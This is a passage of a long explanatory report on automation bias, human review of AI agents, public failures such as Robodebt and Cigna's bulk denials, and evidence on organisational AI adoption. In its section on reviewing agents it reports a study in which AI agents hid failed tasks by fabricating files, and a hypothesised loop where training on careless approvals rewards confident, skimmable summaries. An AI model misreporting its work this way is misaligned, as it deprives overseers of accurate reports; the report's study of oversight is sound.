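Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "reflection machines", programs that ask the reviewer questions, such as what else could explain the symptoms. They accept that too many defeaters could overload people, and that staff could come to treat mandatory questions as a formality. Both ideas still need testing in routine work to see whether they reduce automation bias.

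### Pay, blame and accountability

If people skip checks because they don't think the effort is worthwhile, rewarding accuracy should help. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. However, payments did not significantly improve radiologists' performance in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The radiologists had to judge how much of the AI's evidence they had already taken into account, and a bonus cannot teach that, even though it can motivate someone to trace a path through a maze.

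Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 experiment with 181 professional recruiters, shows how a better system can weaken the incentive to check. The recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI of differing quality. Those with the better AI put less effort into each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one. The result doesn't justify buying the worse system, since a good one might do better still if it worked alone. But a company that upgrades its system can't assume its staff's decisions will improve by the same amount.

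Organisations use accountability more often than bonuses, and its effect depends on what people are accountable for. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2000 experiment by Skitka and her collaborators found that people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, while people accountable only for a separate tracking task did not. Both types of error are forms of over-reliance, so these results do not show whether accountable people also rejected more good advice.

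In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to both relevant and irrelevant information. A reviewer who expects to defend her decision may search the file more thoroughly, find an irrelevant detail, and override a correct recommendation because of it.

Accountability can also increase over-reliance if it applies only to overrides. When an officer has to write a page to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, agreeing is quicker and safer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. In American healthcare, doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from opioids and similar drugs, may become known as "overprescribers" and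 even risk their licences.

Reviewers who defer to a system to avoid blame may not trust it at all, so warning them about its errors would not change what they do. Managers would have to change what reviewers are blamed for. A lender could, for example, ask loan officers for written reasons in a random sample of decisions, including those in which they agreed with the model. Officers would then have the same reason to check before accepting a recommendation as before rejecting one.

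### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who wants to check may no longer be able to. The most widely discussed evidence of this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. The doctors were experienced and still did some examinations without the AI. Before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

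A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without help in the first. Chance could explain that gap, but so could the later patients having fewer adenomas or the doctors having less time.

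Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's prompts. If so, they may need only a reminder that the AI is off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for a year and then test them all on the same recordings.

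Controlled experiments provide some evidence that working with AI changes later decisions. In an earlier study, Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of mistake when they worked alone. In their 2026 experiments, participants again worked with AI first, for 60 cases, and then alone, for 25. Warnings reduced the carry-over. But these participants had picked up a new error within a single experiment rather than lost a skill they already had, and a laboratory task cannot show how long the effect would last in a clinic.

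Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The drawback is that they lose good advice in those cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, Reviewer B was right 885 times with the AI and would have been right 750 times alone. If she worked unaided one day in ten, she would make about 14 more errors per 1,000 cases. The organisation could avoid most of those extra errors by showing her the advice after she had decided and letting her revise her decision. It would also have a record of her unaided judgement, which would show any decline.

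Practice can maintain a skill only if someone has already learned it. A junior doctor who has always had an AI to point out growths may never learn to find them without it, and before-and-after studies of experienced doctors would not detect this.

### Reviewing AI agents

AI agents combine these problems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewing an agent's work wears down the attention, judgement and skill needed to review it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which pointed out that operators who rarely have to intervene are badly prepared to do so in an emergency.

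The person who uses an agent is usually also its reviewer. She wants the task finished, but the agent keeps interrupting to ask for permission. After enough harmless requests, she may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, she might need to know what the agent has already done, what it plans to do next and which files or accounts it could affect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who instead took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

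Such shortcuts are risky because an agent may misreport its own work. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues describe, agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for example by fabricating files. A reviewer who reads only the summary relies on the agent to report its own errors. The reviewer or a separate program has to compare the summary with the log of the agent's actions.

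Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's careless approval counts as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next careless approval more likely. This is plausible, since people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, but it remains a hypothesis about agents. The feedback loop depends on how much developers rely on human approval, and Mitchell and colleagues note that some are moving towards feedback from other AI systems.

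Their remedies include several of those above, such as deciding first, planted errors and unaided practice. They also propose reducing the number of requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and one request in 200 would do serious damage, so the user sees a harmful request every two days on average. If the agent could take safe actions freely and had to ask only about the ten that could do lasting damage, one request in 20 would be harmful, and the user would have much more reason to read each one. This works only if the rules sort the actions correctly. Enforced breaks, task rotation and audits have the added advantage that they do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

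The proposals pay much less attention to under-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a falling rate of disagreement with an agent could be a sign that the user has stopped thinking critically. But a falling rate, like a high acceptance rate, could equally mean that the agent is good, so an organisation would also need test cases, including some that the user should approve.

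One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn to judge those actions. The evidence that AI use is already weakening people's thinking includes users' own accounts and an early study that recorded less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether people have become worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

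Another objection is that better agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are least prepared for the rare failures that remain. Even so, total harm can fall while reviewers get worse. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 actions and its reviewer misses 20% of them, so ten get through. A later version makes five errors, and the reviewer, now less attentive, misses 60%, so three get through. The organisation is worse off only if those three do, on average, more than about three times as much damage as the earlier ten.

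## What went wrong where organisations leaned on automated decisions?

Approval fatigue and lost skills can only affect a process that has a reviewer. In some of the worst public failures of automated decision-making, no one reviewed the decisions, or the reviewer reportedly had about a second for each case.

The table covers four such failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system (MiDAS), the American insurer Cigna's bulk denials of medical claims, and arrests that US police made after wrong facial-recognition matches. It sorts them by who could have stopped a mistake before it did harm.

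| Case | What the computer produced | Who could have stopped a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A debt based on averaged income | Usually nobody, unless the person accused supplied evidence |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud | Nobody, where the computer decided alone |
| Cigna | A batch of claims to deny | A doctor with almost no time for each claim |
| Facial recognition | A possible match for a suspect | A police officer who could have investigated further |

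Only the police officers showed automation bias in the strict sense, because they could have checked the software's output but deferred to it. In the other cases, the people in charge had set up processes with little or no checking, and training reviewers would not have fixed that. Cigna disputes this description of its process.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that income evenly over the period of employment and charged them for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

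As in the earlier example of the benefits office, the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Her employer reported only a total for the financial year, so the system averages her income to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that removes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits. She gets a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing. Correctly confirming online that she earned $26,000 that year would not have changed the result.

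Compliance officers used to prevent such mistakes. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers before Robodebt examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and asked employers for exact pay records where necessary. Robodebt left recipients to find this evidence themselves, often for work from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

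In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that it would calculate most debts by averaging. By late January 2017, it had used averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

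However, putting staff back into the process would not have been enough, because officers who have to apply an unlawful formula will produce unlawful debts no matter how carefully they work. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes an interim phase in which staff handled 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the approach the department was about to automate. The software was also unsophisticated. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described it as a rigid set of business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them.

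Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. The harm became public in December 2016 and January 2017, a few months after the department started sending 20,000 notices a week. Newspapers and social media soon carried many accounts of people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, but ministers defended the scheme and it ran for almost three more years.

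The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judge also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The government promised to refund the money, and in 2021 it agreed to pay a further $112 million. The judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that, in a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and lawyers used them to allege that certain officials had known the scheme was unlawful or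 had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. No court tried that claim, because the parties settled again. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved payments of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation.

Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, which makes the average share at most $3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

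Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), found in March that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, one had misled another department while preparations for the Cabinet submission were under way, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence.

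Reform of automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services and a body to audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the Commission's recommendations fully or in principle. But an opinion piece in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed on either point. It also described current programs in which a person who reviews a decision can't correct the errors they find. They can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.

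### Michigan's fraud findings

The accusation against claimants in Michigan was more serious than the one under Robodebt, because a finding of fraud means the claimant lied. An honest mistake on a form can look the same as a lie in the data, so somebody usually has to ask the claimant what happened.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of them and found the system had been wrong 93% of the time. The Associated Press (2017) adds that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided.

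The review covered only some of the cases, and the error rate may have been different in the others, so the two figures multiplied together don't establish that Michigan falsely accused about 50,000 people. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of every case the system had decided automatically.

The state published the 93% figure in December 2016, more than a year after the period it covered. An official who looked only at the number of fraud findings could have concluded that the system was working well, because the count was the same whether the accusations were true or false. Officials could identify the false accusations only by reviewing the cases again.

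The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) announced that the agency would replace its "antiquated" technology. By then, a crackdown led by the agency had resulted in 90 convictions and charges against 162 people. Michigan therefore had real fraud to find and good reason to want a computer's help.

### Cigna's batches of denials

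At Cigna, an algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and procedures that the company considered acceptable for it. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, according to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). Many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, so a doctor's signature was supposed to reflect a medical judgement.

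In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed the practice, drawing on internal records and interviews with former Cigna officials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 160 hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

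Cigna's system let doctors deny claims without opening the file, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to do 50 at a time. Debbie Day, a former medical director, also alleges that a dashboard recorded how long doctors took over claims and that their speed affected raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What we're reading*. If she is right, a doctor who read every file would have lost money. Doctors could in principle have opened a file and disagreed with the algorithm, so this can be seen as automation bias, but a course on the dangers of automation would not have given them more time or changed how Cigna paid them.

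Cigna denies that it used the algorithm to reject claims without review, and says it did not use the dashboard scores to track individual doctors. In 2023, two members of its health plans brought a class action in federal court in California. They allege, The Hospitalist reports, that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Much of the dispute is over whether a doctor's click after an automated check counts as a review.

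The 300,000 figure counts denied claims, and one patient may have had several. It also includes denials that a careful doctor might have upheld. Successful appeals would be a poor measure of how many denials were wrong. The denied tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars each, and former employees said the company knew many patients would pay a bill of that size rather than appeal.

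### Arrests after a facial-recognition match

A facial-recognition search compares a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. If the culprit is not in the database, every face it returns belongs to an innocent person. A match is therefore a lead, and the police still need other evidence that the person committed the crime.

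The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated arrests that followed the use of facial recognition. One case began with an assault on a security guard in Missouri. According to Slashdot's summary, a transit police detective put a poor-quality image into a facial-recognition program, and police arrested Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the crime scene. He went to jail because he could not pay a $75,000 cash bond, and it took him more than two years to clear his name.

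The Post examined eight known wrongful arrests. Seven of the eight people were Black. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) lists what the police had failed to do:

- In six cases, they did not check an alibi.
- In five, they did not collect key pieces of evidence.
- In three, they ignored the suspect's physical characteristics.
- In two, they ignored evidence that contradicted the match.

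The unchecked alibis fit the weak form of automation bias. The last two items are closer to the strong form, because the police already had the contrary evidence. One person they arrested was visibly pregnant, which should have made them doubt the match.

Some officers tried to confirm a match but used a method that could not do so. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes cases in which police went straight from a match to a photo line-up where the other people looked less like the culprit. Such line-ups led to at least seven wrongful arrests.

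Such a line-up adds little because the software has already selected the man for looking like the culprit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he is guilty, and a witness would pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If she would pick an innocent man only 10% of the time, her choice raises the chance that he is guilty to 40%. But if she would pick him 40% of the time even if he were innocent, as she might given the resemblance, her choice raises the chance to only 14%. The police are counting the same resemblance twice, as the radiologists did with the same shadow.

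These officers may have been careless. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames lax police work as well as automation bias. In the experiments on faces and on Dutch teachers' contracts, people followed advice from other people about as readily as advice from a machine, so a detective who skips the alibi check after a computer match might also skip it after an anonymous tip. We can't tell from eight arrests which explanation is right. The answer affects the remedy, because warnings about AI would do little to help a detective who is careless with every lead.

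Training could help here more than in the other three cases, because the officers were free to investigate. Written rules may not be enough. The Post wrote in its own summary, in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, that police across the country were "routinely violating municipal codes" on the use of the software.

### Did people do any better?

Defenders of automation can reply that officials wrongly accused people of fraud, doctors wrongly refused claims and police arrested the wrong suspects long before they used computers. To answer this, an inquiry has to compare the automated process with the one it replaced.

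In April 2017, Glenn compared Robodebt with the old manual process. About 20% of people who received a discrepancy letter under Robodebt turned out to have no debt, compared with between 17% and 26% under the manual process. He refused to call this an "error rate", because it is reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy even if they have a good explanation. He also concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision.

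However, his comparison counted only debts that disappeared, which left out the most important errors, debts that were too high but still partly owed. Glenn's own report includes three people whose debts fell from $2,203 to $332, from $2,914 to $610 and from $1,442 to $268 after staff looked at their actual pay. Because all three still owed something, the 20% would not have included them, even though their original debts were about five to seven times the correct amount. They had complained to the Ombudsman, so their cases may be unusually bad. The department could not say how typical they were, because it had never estimated how many of its debts were too high.

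The comparison also missed people who owed nothing but never replied. Suppose the department sends 1,000 letters and 400 people respond, as in the pilots. If half of them prove they owe nothing, the no-debt rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The same share of the other 600 may owe nothing, but the system averages their income and bills many of them.

The two processes also dealt with different people. Under the old process, staff investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest of about 300,000 discrepancies a year, while Robodebt was meant to cover them all. Lower-risk cases should include more people with an innocent explanation, so the no-debt rate should have risen. It stayed at about 20%, which could mean that many of these people were not getting their explanations through.

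Even at the same 20% rate, far more people who had no debt would have been affected. The old process affected about 4,000 such people a year. The department planned some 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, which at that rate would have affected more than 156,000.

The Royal Commission compared what officers had done before Robodebt with what they did under it, to find which steps the department had removed. This was more useful than comparing error rates because it showed that getting actual pay records before raising a debt had protected people. It also did not depend on the department's figures.

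Under the old process, though, checking by hand was so expensive that about 280,000 discrepancies a year went unexamined, and some must have been real overpayments. The Commission thought the files officers did review had probably yielded most of the money. Glenn found that the system could calculate a debt accurately if someone entered the right fortnightly income. The department could therefore have automated the letters and the arithmetic, and raised a debt only when it had the pay records.

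Michigan's review checked the computer's findings by examining the same cases again. This is a sound way to measure the computer's errors, but it doesn't show how often staff had wrongly accused people before. To find out, the state would have to re-examine a sample of the staff's decisions in the same way. Staff would have done worse than the computer only if more than nine in ten of their fraud findings were wrong.

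The published records on Cigna show how fast its doctors worked but not how often they were wrong. Doctors who open every file also make mistakes, and a computer might do as well as a doctor on simple billing errors. Cigna could estimate how many denials were wrong by having doctors who don't know the original decision review a random sample of the denied claims in full.

The facial-recognition cases don't show how often the software is wrong, or whether it leads to more wrongful arrests than mistaken witnesses do in ordinary police work. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that the Post obtained records of the software's use in more than 1,000 investigations. Dividing the eight known wrongful arrests by that number wouldn't give a meaningful error rate, because reporters could count only the mistakes that had come to light, and the police routinely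 failed to tell defendants that they had used the software. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it, and their lawyers have no reason to ask about the quality of the photograph.

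## Are organisations failing to use AI that would help them?

Failures such as Robodebt give organisations a reason to be careful with automation. Many governments, business groups, economists and AI companies think organisations are now too careful, and most of these critics would gain from faster adoption. Governments want economic growth. Business groups such as the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) represent both sellers and potential buyers of technology. AI companies want customers, and Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that Anthropic named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth in its filing to go public.

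Microsoft, which sells AI tools, claims in a heading of its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) that "Workers are ready. Their organizations aren't." But by its own count, only about one worker in ten is skilled with AI and held back by an unprepared employer. About twice as many are skilled and have employers that support them. Both figures depend partly on workers' own accounts of how well they use AI.

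Economists have less to sell, and some make a more modest claim. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), they told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that the use of AI is "wide but shallow". This describes how firms use AI but doesn't show that they are wrong to use it that way.

### How many organisations use AI?

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives a much lower US Census Bureau figure of 25.0% of business establishments. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, put the share at about 20% in 2025 among firms with at least ten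 employees.

Part of the gap depends on whether researchers count firms or workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes Census research in which 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Large employers use AI more often, so a sample with many large firms gives a higher share. Use also varies by industry, and Lichtenberg reports that more than 60% of US computing and publishing firms use AI.

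Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau started asking about AI use "in any business function", so its earlier figures are not directly comparable. Surveys tend to count even minimal use, so a firm with 500 employees may count as a user if one of them drafts emails with a chatbot. *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (Axios, 2026) describes a survey in which about 90% of companies had adopted general-purpose chatbots, but they were slower to build AI into their existing workflows.

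Yotzov and colleagues' other results suggest that much of this use is light. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% reported that it had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years.

Even a very useful tool could produce that result. Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by 40%, and every employee spends 1.5 hours a week on tasks done with it. Without AI, those tasks would take 2.5 hours, so each employee saves one hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week. If all of that time went into extra sales, an executive could still miss the increase amid the normal variation in sales.

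Peck quotes a harsher conclusion from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who wrote that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology sector. Slok's evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven big technology firms. But flat averages cannot show how those companies would have done without AI.

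### When is it a mistake not to use AI?

Adoption figures can't show whether an organisation is wrong to go without AI. A two-person plumbing business and a hospital each count as one non-user, though the hospital probably has far more to gain. To show under-use, someone has to compare the AI with what the organisation does now and include all the costs.

Jabarian and Henkel made most of that comparison in a field experiment on job interviews (*Voice AI in Firms*, 2025). A recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer, using the interview and a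 standardised test. The direct comparison between AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026).

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics, with a natural opening and closing | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender-based discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

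For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 100 more offers. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These results include the 5% of interviews that applicants ended because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the 7% in which the AI had technical problems.

Most of the gain came from the extra offers. Recruiters seem unlikely to have made these simply by lowering their standards, because among applicants who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In the 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

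The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on interview quality, offers and retention. If managers had relied on this opinion, they might well have rejected a system that worked. Applicants were more open to the AI, and 78% of those who had a choice picked it.

The benefit still has to exceed the cost. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. One likely reason is that they had already heard the answers in their own interviews. But the AI could save time overall. Suppose a recruiter spends 20 minutes on an interview and five on the review. If the AI does the interview and her review takes ten minutes, she saves 15 minutes, which the company can weigh against the price of the software.

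This is good evidence that similar companies would gain from similar systems. It applies less well to a firm that hires one engineer a year. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's main advantage is consistency, which matters most when many recruiters conduct the same interview repeatedly. A month is also a short time to judge a new employee. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered the study in advance, and the company had no part in the analysis.

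### An eye test that few clinics used

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a real product similar to the hypothetical eye program described earlier. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor having to interpret them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the program on 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87% of the people who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not.

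Clinics were slow to adopt this kind of test. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports about 15,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease in a large set of American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and most of them need regular eye checks. The number of claims is very small even though the data miss tests that clinics did not bill for and there was no dedicated billing code until 2021.

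Whether a clinic should buy such a program depends partly on whose benefits count. Suppose the camera, software and training cost $15,000 a year, and the clinic earns $25 from each test after paying for staff time. The clinic then needs 600 tests a year to break even. If each diabetic patient is tested once a year, a practice with 300 of them would lose $7,500 a year, while one with 2,000 would make $35,000. The small practice has a sound financial reason to refuse, but some of its patients may lose sight that an early test could have saved. The health system may therefore be underusing the program even though the practice is acting sensibly. A higher payment per test or a camera shared between practices would help more than telling doctors to be less cautious.

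### Good reasons to hold back

The benefits of a new technology can take years to appear. Peck notes that electricity took decades to transform factories and that computers were also slow to raise productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also rearranged the machines and the work.

AI may follow the same pattern. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026) reports that tools that fitted easily into existing routines mostly brought little benefit. One operations director explained that an individual employee has no authority to change how the work is done.

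A company that has bought AI and seen no return may therefore be partway through a worthwhile change or wasting its money. At first, its accounts would look the same in either case. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. This fits the theory of delayed returns, but executives who have already paid for AI may just be hopeful.

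Some AI tools save no time because someone has to check their output. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report, and an AI drafts it in five minutes. She saves half an hour if checking and correcting the draft takes 25 minutes, but nothing if it takes 55. A mathematician interviewed for a study by Anthropic (2025) said that, with verification included, work took about as long with AI as without it.

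AI Founders, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that about 55% of the AI uses Anthropic's researchers discussed with the 58 companies had raised output or quality, while about 19% had yet to produce any business value. In roughly a quarter of those unsuccessful cases, checking had taken up the time saved.

AI agents make the problem worse because they produce so much. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company's output per person still rose, so people can benefit without reading every word, but they need some way of choosing what to read.

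Pressure to correct under-use can create over-reliance, especially if managers measure the time saved but not the errors. If the analyst skips the 25 minutes of checking, she appears to save 55 minutes on each report instead of 30. To a company that wants to show a return on AI, the project looks successful until one of the mistakes does some damage.

Waiting for a better or cheaper product can also be rational. Suppose a system costs £100,000 and would save a clinic £30,000 a year for five years, a net gain of £50,000. If next year's version will cost £60,000 and save £40,000 a year for the remaining four years, waiting brings a net gain of £100,000. Buying now and replacing the system after a year would bring only £30,000. But if next year's version has the same price and performance, waiting reduces the gain from £50,000 to £20,000.

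A clinic could make this argument every year and never buy anything. The calculation also omits what staff would learn from using the first version and what patients lose while the clinic waits. US firms overall do not seem to be postponing their plans. Lichtenberg reports that the share using AI is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

Finally, the AI may not be good enough at the work. Anthropic roughly halved its own productivity forecasts after studying how often Claude succeeded at different tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude failed more often as the work became more complex. The study used conversations from November 2025, and newer models probably fail less often at the same tasks.

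Doubts about reliability also limit what people use AI for. Concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of Anthropic's 2025 interviews with 125 scientists. But a model can be worth using even if it makes mistakes. An employee may finish a good AI draft faster than she could write her own, and a clinic with no specialist may prefer an imperfect test to none.

### What holds people back inside firms

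After an organisation adopts AI, its staff may still avoid it or use it without saying so. In the 2025 study, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, and 69% mentioned social stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker reported telling no one about their own process and staying silent when a colleague said they hated AI.

The 69% who mentioned stigma had not necessarily experienced it or used AI less because of it. Most participants clearly did use AI, since 86% said it saved them time. They came from online platforms for paid tasks, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most workers.

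Workers' concern that others will judge them for using AI has some basis. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to think them lazier and less competent than if they had used a different tool. When other participants read descriptions of employees, they judged those who got help from AI more harshly than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it, while frequent users tended to prefer one who did.

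The participants judged people they knew only from a short description, whereas a manager who has seen an employee's work for years has better evidence of whether she is lazy. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job, and it may fade as more managers use AI themselves. But while it lasts, an employee can have a good personal reason to avoid a tool that would help her employer.

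When stigma leads employees to hide their use of AI, their colleagues can't learn from them, and their manager can't tell which tasks the tool is good for. A reviewer who doesn't know that an AI wrote a document won't know to look for the mistakes AI tends to make, such as invented references. Stigma can therefore contribute to both under-use and over-reliance in the same office.

The interviews at 58 companies suggest that social attitudes are only part of the explanation. AI Founders lists how often different obstacles came up, again citing The Decoder:

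- too much AI output to check: 49 mentions
- resistance from staff: 43
- the need for expert checking and testing: 42
- sceptical customers: 13
- regulation: 4

Two of the three most common obstacles are about checking, and AI Founders argues that some resistance comes from reviewers who object to the extra work. If so, what an AI company calls "resistance to change" may partly be a reasonable complaint about workload, and managers could reduce the resistance by giving reviewers more time.

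These counts come from companies that already use Claude. They exclude any companies that decided against AI because of regulation or customers' objections, so the last two numbers may be too low. Some of the businesses Peck describes are holding back partly because they fear liability.

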